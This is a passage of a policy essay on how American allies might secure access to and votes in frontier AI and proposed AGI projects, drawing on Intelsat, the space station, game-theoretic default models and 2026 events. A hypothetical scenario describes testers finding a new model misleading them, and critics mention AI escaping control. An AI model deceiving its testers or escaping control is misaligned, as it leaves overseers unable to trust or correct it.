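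Britain's case is more surprising, because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a set of US organisations. A senior official explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal lets American companies share models with Britain but does not require them to.

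In June OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the federal government had vetted, which shut out most American users too. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe this should become the long-term default. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reported second-hand that Washington would refuse the G7 allies access to Anthropic's best models, but ENISA's later access shows that any such refusal did not last for the EU.

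The record fits Leicht's distinction between kinds of parity fairly well. Allies kept pace with the US market in access to Fable, the model on general sale, but fell weeks or months behind in access to Mythos, the restricted one. An AGI project's best model would probably be more like Mythos. Leicht expects data centres to help allies only a little with restricted models, and thinks allies would mainly have to meet American security standards, including standards on ties to China.

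It is less clear whether companies can protect their foreign customers. Anthropic objected publicly to the June directive and had its models back within three weeks, which is consistent with successful lobbying. But the administration had its own reasons to relent. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the directive wrecked the government's programme to export American AI. Allies also had trouble finding out the rules. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration's framework for new models was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear whether it barred sharing those models with foreign governments.

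### A share or a revocable service

Some writers regard any access to a model without its weights as a service that Washington can end. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the June directive as an example of the control the United States can exert over any AI developer. Brookings warns that countries could remain formally sovereign but lose practical control of the systems they depend on. Leicht agrees about ordinary subscriptions and online access, whose terms buyers usually cannot enforce, and adds that a country cannot stockpile AI as it can oil. But he thinks a good contract, backed by a data centre, can make access reliable enough to build an economy on.

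Requiring an ally to hold the weights is too strict a test of whether it has a share. Europe could not use its crew hours away from the space station, and they would be worthless if the Americans left. They were still a share, because the United States had to give a year's notice to withdraw and would have damaged its own station by cutting Europe off. How quickly the lead state can revoke a right, and what it loses by doing so, matter more than whether the partner can use it independently. By that standard, allies today have a service rather than a share. The June order took effect within hours and did the US government little direct harm, although it hurt Anthropic considerably.

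A contract could make access more like a share by stating a number of hours, covering successor models and requiring notice before any cut. A ninety-day notice period would have been longer than the whole June suspension. A developer could sign such a contract but would still have to obey an export order. The US government could bind itself, at least on paper, but Leicht prefers deals with developers because the government tends to reopen its own agreements over unrelated disputes, as Britain found with food standards. Both the developer and the government would probably have to sign an agreement for an allied share.

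Even then, Leicht accepts that an ally could still be cut off completely. He recommends keeping some secure domestic data centres for national security work, with suitable contracts, and having a developer among close allies that stays fairly close to the frontier. In Europe, that developer might be Mistral, a French company. An ally with this fallback would lose its best model in a dispute but could keep its hospitals and ministries running on an older one. The harm would depend on how fast the frontier was moving, since a lag of a few months matters more when the leading models are speeding up their own development.

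## Rights of use and rights of decision in proposed AGI partnerships

Suppose South Korea has a tenth of the computing hours in a US-led AGI project and may use the newest model the project releases. In March the project starts a training run ten times larger than the last one. In June testers find signs that the new model is misleading them, and the managers carry on. In September the project's engineers start using the model to design its successor, and in December Korea gets a restricted version. Korea has received every hour the agreement promised, but nobody consulted it on any of these decisions.

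A lead state can readily give partners computing time because they use it after the lead state has made the important choices. Sharing decisions means giving up more control. If Korea can block a training run, the United States can no longer decide alone when to start one. The space station's agreements reflect this difference, since Europe picks its own experiments but NASA, as chair, can settle a deadlock over how the whole station operates.

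Lacking a say in decisions could matter much more in an AGI project than in the ISS or ITER. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, expect the board of the first such project to have ultimate authority over how its AGI behaves, including when the model's written rules are unclear or need changing. They argue that the project could become a de facto world government if the AI then improved itself quickly enough, though they call this speculative. Even without such rapid improvement, someone has to write the model's rules, and a right to computing hours gives an ally no part in writing them.

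### What an ally could share, block or only hear about

The table gives rough judgements about how much say an ally could hope to negotiate.

| Decision | Most an ally could probably get | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which company builds the model | A vote | The choice is rare and seldom urgent |
| When to start a large training run | Advance notice, and a vote on the safety rules for all runs | A veto for every partner could stall the project |
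| The model's goals and limits | A vote | Every user has to live with them |
| Using a new model inside the project | Notice | Engineers would do this every day, at secure sites |
| When to release a model | A vote | A delay is costly but reversible |
| Who may hold the weights | A veto | Nobody can recall a copy, and the United States would usually want to refuse too |
| Military use | A veto at its own data centre | The United States refused to give its station partners more than this |
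| An emergency halt | Power to stop its own data centre | Waiting for a vote could be dangerous |

Internal use is probably the biggest gap in allies' decision rights, because an ally that voted only on releases could be voting on a model a year older than the one the project was using internally. A vote is also worth little to an ally that sees the test results late, so allies should ask for prompt access to those results along with any vote.

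The wording of a voting rule can matter as much as the number of votes. Suppose the United States has 52% of the votes and a model fails a safety test. If the project needs a two-thirds majority to continue, the allies can stop it by withholding their votes, but if it needs a two-thirds majority to stop, the United States can continue even if every ally votes to stop.

### Intelsat's votes in 1964

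The satellite organisation Intelsat is the main precedent for giving allies votes in an American-led project. Its founders signed interim terms in Washington in August 1964. The American member was Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 law. The US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat had the largest vote in Intelsat and also managed the satellite system.

Each Intelsat member had votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the cost it had agreed to pay. Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1%, but the annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0%. The annex is almost certainly right, because Forethought also reports that the American share could never fall below 50.5%, and a starting share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%.

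The governing committee tried to decide unanimously. If it could not, it decided by a majority of votes cast, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Fourteen matters required the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 votes. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, the price of using the system and Comsat's fee as manager.

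The United States therefore needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) had 8.5 together, which left it four short. Britain (8.4), France (6.1) or Germany (6.1) could supply the rest alone, and Italy and Switzerland could do so together (4.2). The United States needed some European support, but no single European country could block it. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could pass nothing without the United States.

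If the committee had not decided within 60 days, a decision needed only 8.5 votes beyond the largest member's. This rule applied to the choice of satellite for the first global network, and to budget items, contracts and launches for the early phases. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with all three the United States could then overrule the whole of Europe. Europe could not have prevented this by boycotting a meeting, because a quorum also required only 8.5 votes beyond the largest member's.

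According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on bringing these three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. But if Europe stayed united, the United States needed all three to approve a contract, so Japan, with 2% of the votes, could have held one up by siding with Europe.

New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. The thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 would not change.

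| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

After full expansion, the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan would no longer be enough for the United States to reach even the lower threshold. But the United States could get all 12.5 votes it needed from new members, without any European votes. A protection based on a fixed number of votes can therefore weaken as the lead state admits friendly members. A rule requiring the consent of a certain number of founders would better protect allies in an AGI project.

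Intelsat's rules on use were less strict. The committee was to give members the satellite capacity they requested as far as it could, taking their quotas into account. It was also to set a charge per unit of use. A country with 2% of the votes could in principle use 5% of the system if it paid for that capacity.

The members also had stronger legal remedies than partners in the station or ITER. A member that was three months late with a payment lost its rights until it paid. The members also agreed to create an impartial tribunal for legal disputes, although the agreement setting it up was not yet in force when Britain printed the texts in 1966.

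### The 1973 terms

The interim terms committed the members to negotiate permanent ones, with a target of January 1970. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years.

The permanent agreement (United Nations, 1981) capped any one member of the board at 40% of the votes. The other board members divided the excess equally. If the United States had been entitled to 52% on a board of 20, for example, each of the other 19 would have gained about 0.6 percentage points. This would have made a noticeable difference to a member with 1.5% but very little to one with 10%.

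The board could make important decisions in two ways. The first required the support of at least four members who together held two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it if it held 40%. The second required the support of all but three members, however many votes they held. On a board of 20, 17 members could therefore overrule the United States and two others. The United States needed three other members on its side to block a decision, whereas in 1964 it had needed none.

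The permanent agreement also tied votes more closely to use. A member's investment share was based on its share of the traffic, and its votes were based on the part of its investment share that came mainly from international traffic. A similar rule in an AGI project would favour whoever bought the most computing, probably the Americans, so the allies would need a cap like Intelsat's.

The United States gave up so much despite its technical advantage. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they did not have the technology. But the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system would have undermined that influence. It also needed other countries to agree to ground stations and radio frequencies.

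The allies got votes mainly because the United States wanted willing partners. This bodes well for allies if Washington comes to value their consent to AGI, but it is weak evidence that they could extract votes from a reluctant government. The United States had also secured its preferred type of satellite while it still had a majority, in an orbit that suited cheap ground stations, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought accepts that Washington may be less willing to give up later control of AGI if it expects its lead to grow.

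### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill based his proposal "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, on Intelsat's 1964 terms. The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their part in the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, although Taiwan could become an ordinary member.

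Members would contribute money, goods or services. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

With its 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. MacAskill's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders for major decisions, and the draft treaty lists these as:

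- which company develops the AGI
- limits on the rules that govern the model's behaviour, for example to stop it being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to a private company
- whether to exclude a willing applicant, and which non-members are in good standing
- enforcement of the treaty and amendments to it

Under the summary's rule, the United States would need the support of five of its eight fellow founders to pass a major decision, so any four of them could block it. The other founders could not pass one without the United States either. The rule would protect them much better than the space station's partners are protected, and it covers several of the most important decisions.

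The draft treaty, however, drops the requirement for two-thirds of the founders and requires only two-thirds of votes. The omission is serious because companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and the fewer shares that carry votes, the larger the American fraction of the vote.

| Which shares carry votes | US share of votes | Further points of equity the US needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 |
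| The founders' 67 points, and all 23 points on sale, bought by countries | 57.8% | 8 |
| The founders' 67 points, and 11 points bought by countries, with companies buying the other 12 | 66.7% | None |
| The founders' 67 points only | 77.6% | None |

The headline figure of 52% applies only to the first row. The other rows are based on the assumption that the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing carries no votes, which seems likely because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Because the project would sell its remaining shares in stages, it could begin in the situation shown in the last row, where the United States can make every major decision alone. MacAskill could easily fix this by copying the founders' test into the treaty.

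The list of major decisions also omits the annual budget, the division of computing power and the start of a training run. Allies would have some influence over training, because the project's "responsible scaling policy", which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, needs approval by a two-thirds vote. That influence would be meaningful if the policy set out when training must pause. The phrase "when to deploy a model" might not cover use inside the project, so Korea could still be in the position it was in that September.

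The interim terms would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that people will design better permanent arrangements once they have advanced AI to help them. That is a reasonable argument for not settling everything now, but the interim terms would keep the American majority in place while the project chose the rules for its first AGI, and the partners might find those rules difficult to change afterwards.

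MacAskill and Hadshar also offer a simple calculation in favour of shared control. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent and that the project cannot act without all four. Under Intelsat for AGI, one government can make ordinary decisions alone, so the calculation supports the founders' test much better than it supports a 52% share.

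One reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, questions whether the member governments would be independent of one another. Citizens often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so the same political movement could come to power in several member countries. Dukakis would prefer a system that can survive several failures at once. Another reader, damc4, expects officials who control AGI to use it for their own benefit, as a company's owners might, and suggests training AI on many small computers with different owners.

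MacAskill and Hadshar favour governments over companies because democracies have more legitimacy and more experience of limiting political power. This only partly answers damc4, because no democracy has had to restrain officials who controlled an AGI. But damc4 concedes that decentralised training may not be possible yet, which makes it a poor alternative for now.

### Why Washington might agree

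MacAskill argues that the project would let the United States entrench its lead. Allies would share the cost, send researchers and give American buyers priority for advanced chips. They could also help persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production. American researchers who distrust their own government might be more willing to join an international project and accept strict security.

Allies' offer to share costs looks like a weaker reason for the United States to give them a vote since the 2025 trade deals, which secured allied money without one. A promise to stop training rival models is probably a better offer, because the United States cannot easily get that from friendly governments without an agreement. The promise's value depends on whether those governments could otherwise build a serious competitor.

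MacAskill suggests that, besides withholding machines and researchers, allies might threaten to close their markets to American AI, supply China, or start their own project on the model of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Some countries might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He accepts that much of this seems unlikely now, but argues that the threats need not be very believable because the United States would be giving up so little.

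That argument is fair for ordinary decisions, which the United States would control anyway, but less convincing for major decisions. An American president might well regard a foreign veto over releasing a model as a large concession. No former American official interviewed mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint in the ASML negotiations.

MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly. They will then make larger sacrifices, and frightened allies will make more extreme threats. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, in which case sharing the cost will be relatively important to them. He also worries that an international project could be slow, badly run or a dangerous concentration of power.

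### Buying shares on the market

Open global investment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2025 working paper, would give foreigners a stake in AGI without creating a new international organisation. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and foreign governments, funds and individuals could buy shares in them.

This approach relies on company law and property rights, which investors already understand. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that governments could set it up in months, while a project modelled on Intelsat or CERN would take years. The estimate seems fair for buying shares, but a new safety framework could take longer. Intelsat's members took two years to agree on interim terms, even though they postponed the difficult questions.

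In the same comparison, the host government and the companies' leaders have final authority. A Japanese pension fund that owned 5% of the voting shares in an AGI company would receive 5% of any dividends, after the company had paid tax to the United States. It could vote for directors but could not expect a vote on a training run, and its shares would not reserve any computing time for Japanese hospitals. American investment screening also discourages foreign buyers from asking for more rights, as the Gulf funds found.

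A minority shareholder's main protections are the courts and the interest of other rich and influential investors in defending property rights. Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard for foreign governments, in which data centres would keep running only while enough of those governments regularly sent a signed message. For example, with ten countries and four required messages, any seven countries could stop the data centres by staying silent, but no single country could.

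Critics doubt that even the United States can credibly promise to leave such valuable companies in private hands. Bostrom replies that this affects whether countries will adopt the model, not whether it would be desirable. He adds that investors' willingness to buy American bonds shows they trust the United States to honour its financial commitments. The bond market is limited evidence, because repaying a debt does not require the US government to give foreigners influence over its most important technology.

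Other critics say that share ownership does too little about misuse or AI that escapes control, and would not help bring about a pause. Bostrom thinks governments could extend the model to cover most of these problems, but agrees that a pause would need a different proposal. The researcher Wei Dai objects that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people retroactively for responding to existing incentives, though he would allow higher taxes. One reader in the discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* thought the approach could work only if regulators intervened.

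An ally could obtain these shares more easily than a treaty, but it would have to negotiate separately for guaranteed use of a model or a say in its release.

### Proposals based on CERN, the station and fighter jets

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) takes from the station, ITER and CERN the idea of pooling money for equipment that has become too expensive for most institutions, which in AI means very large computing clusters. But he sees a "serious disanalogy", because these projects include adversaries and have few military uses, whereas AI is a strategic asset that spies would try to steal.

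Belfield is right about who could join, but the objection is weaker against the station's methods for dividing use. Europe, Japan, Canada and the United States had largely agreed on those methods, and had settled their dispute over military use, before Russia joined.

Belfield prefers a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, with the F-35 fighter programme as the closest precedent. Its allied members belong to one of three tiers according to how much they pay. The tier affects how much technology they receive, which contracts their companies can bid for and how soon they get access. This right of use is sophisticated but insecure. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system.

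Belfield compares an allied project with a private one and a purely American one. In his judgement, the allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. He argues that it would be safer partly because several governments would make the decisions, so the allies would need real votes to provide that benefit. F-35-style tiers alone would give them only technology and a place in the queue. Belfield also counts joint decision-making as a disadvantage for the United States, though it could partly mitigate this, and he expects allies to want at least "some insight and consultation".

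To address the feasibility problem, he proposes starting with a pilot project and increasing investment if it works. This would let the United States test its partners' security before sharing much. It could also leave the allies in a pilot that handled modest models while the important training continued elsewhere, so they would need a date or a result that triggered the next stage.

A project modelled on CERN would spread control more widely. The comparison of Bostrom's proposal with its rivals assumes that all governments, or the United Nations, would be in charge of such a project. It gives the CERN and Intelsat models the same poor rating for protecting secrets, below that of a private company, but rates both slightly above open investment for enforcing safety standards within the project.

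In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making one secure consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A global moratorium would stop everyone else, and members would share the benefits "equitably". As in ITER's treaty, "equitably" is a looser promise than "equally", so a small member would want its share defined before giving up its own AI development. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

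Some proposals would give American allies less say than Intelsat did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for limiting AI development, not for sharing a project. Its executive council would at first include only the United States and China, and it could take new action only if both agreed. Japan and the Netherlands would begin without a vote on the council, even if they supplied essential parts of the AI industry.

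## Whether decisive stakes defeat a sharing agreement

Allies would sign an agreement on AGI before anyone had built it, and would receive much of their share only afterwards. Crew hours on the space station and data from ITER do not change the balance of power between countries, but AGI might. If it did, the United States would gain most from breaking the agreement just when the allies' share had become most valuable and they had the least power to object.

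NASA's broken promises did less lasting harm than a broken AGI-sharing agreement could. Canada lost its flight to the Gateway, but it was no weaker relative to the United States afterwards and could bargain over a replacement. Negele and colleagues describe a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers could shape other countries' growth by choosing who gets access and on what terms. An ally that had become an AGI-taker would have much less to bargain with than Canada did.

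### Why a stronger partner's promise can be worthless

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how a commitment problem can stop two states from making a deal that both prefer to war. Suppose one state's military power is growing. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it will demand more and the other state will have to give way. The declining state may therefore attack early, mainly because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. The change in power is enough to give the rising state a reason to break the deal, even though neither side is dishonest or mistaken about the other's motives.

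Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a bargain fails when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which in the simplest case is what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. Peace then fails if one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. A 30-point rise in one period would be too much, but the same rise spread evenly over six periods would not.

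Powell lists several reasons why a party may be unable to commit itself, including that one Congress cannot bind the next. The station's partners faced a version of this problem in the American funding clause.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to rival states and finds a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. Allies would not go to war with the United States over a share of AGI. Instead of attacking early, they would refuse to sign an agreement, or withhold machines and memory chips while the Americans still needed them. The more likely loss among allies is that they fail to make an agreement that would have helped both sides, because nobody trusts it enough.

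*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between the United States and China, goes further and argues that no realistic commitment can change states' incentives when they think their survival is at stake. That claim is too pessimistic for most forms of allied share, because American survival would not depend on whether Japan received its computing hours. It is more convincing for a copy of the model's weights, if Washington feared that the copy would reach China.

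### A small model of default

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. In each period, the allies' inputs, such as chips and electricity, are worth *c* to the United States, and it gives up *s* by providing the allies' share. If the United States defaults, it keeps that period's inputs without providing the share, but it receives no inputs from the next period onward. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the United States values the next period compared with the present one.

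Honouring the deal indefinitely is worth (*c* − *s*)/(1 − *d*), while defaulting is worth *c*, once. Honouring it is therefore at least as good as defaulting when *d* is at least *s*/*c*.

With *c* = 10 and *s* = 4, the United States gets 6 in every period if it honours the deal, or 10 once if it defaults. The threshold for *d* is 0.4, so a government that values next year at least half as much as this year would honour the deal. Now suppose AI helps American companies make the machines and materials themselves, and *c* falls to 3. The United States would then lose 1 in every period by honouring the deal, so it would default whatever the value of *d*.

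| Situation | *c* | *s* | Lowest *d* at which the deal holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Inputs become easier to replace | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Inputs become mostly replaceable | 3 | 4 | None |
| Sharing becomes much more costly | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Sharing would give up a decisive advantage | 10 | 12 | None |

AGI could push both numbers in the wrong direction, by making allied inputs easier to replace and an exclusive model more valuable to keep.

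If everyone knew when *c* would fall to 3, the deal could collapse long before then. The allies would supply nothing in the period when they expected a default, so the United States would have no reason to pay them in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the date prevents this. If *d* is 0.9 and each period brings a 10% chance that the inputs will lose their value, the United States in effect discounts the future at 0.81, well above the threshold of 0.4. The deal would hold unless the chance in each period exceeded about 56%.

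In the model, the allies respond to a default by stopping supply for good. This assumption favors the allies, and the Dutch record on ASML makes it doubtful. If they stopped for only one period and then forgave the default, *d* would have to be at least 0.67. The allies must also remain able to carry out the threat. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot keep them honest because the victim cannot retaliate. An ally would survive a broken AGI agreement, but if it lost all its leverage at once, it would be similarly unable to retaliate.

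The model also treats the United States as a single decision-maker with fixed intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how Washington could reassure adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a country's intentions can change when its officials change, or when those officials gain power. An ally likewise worries that the next administration's intentions will differ from those of the current one.

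Patell and Guest add that AI-driven growth could make sums that are very large today look trivial. A $50 billion penalty for default might therefore deter a president in 2027 but not one in 2035. Growth could also help the allies, because the United States would then lose little by paying them their share of the revenue. Allies should probably expect the United States to keep promises of money for longer than promises of military or technical advantage.

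### Secrecy, divisibility and speed

The station's partners can count the hours their experiments receive, but allies in an AGI project might not notice if their hours were running on an older AI model. If the allies took two periods to notice a default, the United States would collect free inputs for twice as long, and the threshold in the model would rise from 0.4 to 0.63.

Outsiders already have trouble seeing what American developers are doing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually extensive access for an outside group, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers speed up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's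 models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, so an ally relying on public reviews would have waited 16 weeks for it.

METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Allies could ask for an inspector with the same right. The allies would not see the evidence, but would know when an important conclusion depended on material the project had withheld.

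An ally cannot hold 8.3% of being the first country with AGI, the way Europe holds 8.3% of the station's power. But Powell argues that a prize nobody can divide does not by itself prevent a bargain. Because war is destructive, there is always some arrangement that both sides would prefer to it, such as a lottery that gives each side the same chance of the prize as a war would. The hard part is getting the winner to respect the result. In an AGI project, the United States could compensate allies with money, computing hours or votes for letting it go first, but it would have to keep providing these once it was ahead.

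An AGI project may differ from the station most in its speed. More than 14 years passed between Reagan's invitation and the launch of the first module, which gave the partners time to renegotiate, protest and wait for another administration. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Intelsat's interim terms took two years to negotiate. At the new pace, a negotiation of that length would span as much progress as about four years did before.

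The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Even the lower figures are a problem for a treaty on the station's timetable, because faster progress could make allied inputs replaceable sooner, and a government that expects everything to change within two years has less reason to value what its partners would supply in ten years.

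### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In early December 2026, American companies and agencies had to decide how widely to share a strategic result that AI had helped to find. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

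The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they defended continuing the research, arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies told the public that the discoveries existed. The NSA also urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). British and Australian agencies joined a wider call for faster adoption (Kovacs 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

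Britain's position is the most informative for other allies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. He said questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". One of America's closest intelligence partners received the warning but left the Americans to explain the secrecy. It is unclear whether Japan or the Netherlands heard anything before the public did.

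ITER's rule that every member has a right to every result would have worked badly here. Under that rule, MacAskill's proposed AGI project, with its nine founders, would have had to send a method for breaking encryption to eight foreign governments. A leak from any of them could have exposed the others before they repaired their systems. An AGI agreement would need an exception for dangerous results, but the government that controlled the exception could use it to keep the most valuable results for itself. A fixed deadline for briefing cleared officials in every partner country would limit that power without requiring publication.

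The case is only weak evidence that Washington would cheat its allies. Keeping a weakness quiet until people can fix it is normal practice in computer security, and the American agencies published the advice that other countries needed most. There is no public sign that the United States delayed the warning to exploit the weaknesses, although the NSA, which also spies on foreign communications, would have had an obvious motive. The companies expect their advantage to be temporary. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs" and plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

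### What could keep the United States in the deal

The most direct reply to the objection is that the United States would still need chips and power after building AGI, which would keep *c* high. A country with AGI would want to run as many copies of it as it could, so its demand for memory, lithography machines and electricity might rise at first. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that better research can partly replace more chips, but AI systems doing that research would need chips too.

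Forethought concedes that American dependence on ASML and TSMC could end if the United States built up a domestic industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The reply therefore holds for the years just before and after AGI, but allies should not count on it for decades.

Allies could also insist on receiving their share early. In the model, if the United States had to hand over each period's share before the allies supplied that period's inputs, it would honour the deal whenever *c* was larger than *s*, whatever the value of *d*. Canada's astronaut, for example, flew around the Moon before Canada had delivered its robotic arm. But Washington would then risk an ally taking its share and failing to deliver.

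Assets that the United States cannot take back, such as chips that an ally owns or staff it has already trained, are better still. Suppose half the share, worth 2 of the 4, is permanently in allied hands. The United States can then save only 2 of *s* by defaulting. The threshold falls to 0.2 when *c* is 10, and it is 0.67 when *c* is 3, so the deal can survive the fall in *c* that destroyed it before. Washington would agree to this only if it valued the allies' early contributions enough to accept a worse bargain later.

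Control over data centres on allied soil would mainly affect *d*, because a host could shut down the site as soon as a default occurred. A government that values next year at 80% of this year values next week at more than 99% of this week. If the allies could respond within a week, the deal could hold even when sharing had become burdensome and the threshold was 0.9.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how rules built into AI chips could support international agreements, similarly argues that if the parties could detect violations almost immediately, a cheat would have to win a decisive advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. For allies, though, a quick response helps only if the data centres they host matter to the United States. The United States could keep its most important training runs at home and leave its allies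 with data centres it could do without.

Fearon's theory gives a reason why Washington might still put something important abroad. A rising state can benefit from transferring some of the sources of its new strength, because this makes others less afraid of what it will do later. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. An American project that could not run without Norwegian or Japanese data centres would give its hosts a weaker version of this guarantee. It would also make the United States vulnerable in a new way, so a president would need a strong reason to accept it.

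The reply with the broadest effect is that AGI may bring a gradual advantage instead of a decisive one. Then *s* would rise slowly, *c* would fall slowly, and *d* would be higher because the United States would have more reason to care about future cooperation. Powell's condition also favours a long series of small shifts over one large jump. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept.

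Military history gives this reply some support. Negele and colleagues count tanks, stealth technology and early reconnaissance satellites among the few arguable "wonderweapons". Some writers see a preview of AGI-based warfare in the 1991 Gulf War, when a technologically superior coalition quickly overwhelmed Iraq's large army. Critics answer that Iraq's poor training, command and morale also contributed to its defeat.

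Economists disagree just as widely about growth. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add only 1.1% to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, while others expect growth of well over 10% a year. His forecast predates the advances of 2026, so it now looks low. But even very fast growth would not necessarily let one country dominate the rest.

American leaders would not know in advance which of these forecasts was right. That uncertainty helps the allies, because a government unsure whether its lead is decisive takes a serious risk if it alienates its suppliers. The uncertainty would not help them for long if AI improved as rapidly as MacAskill and Hadshar think possible. The project could then choose whether to give power back to others and whether to honor a promise of a later share. Allies could rely at most on what they already held.

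Intelsat supports a more political reply. Forethought argues that the United States shared satellite communications because they were strategically important. Washington wanted willing partners, so their consent was part of *c*, and better American satellites could not replace it. Consent could also matter for AGI if the United States wanted foreign markets to accept its systems and rivals to feel less threatened by them.

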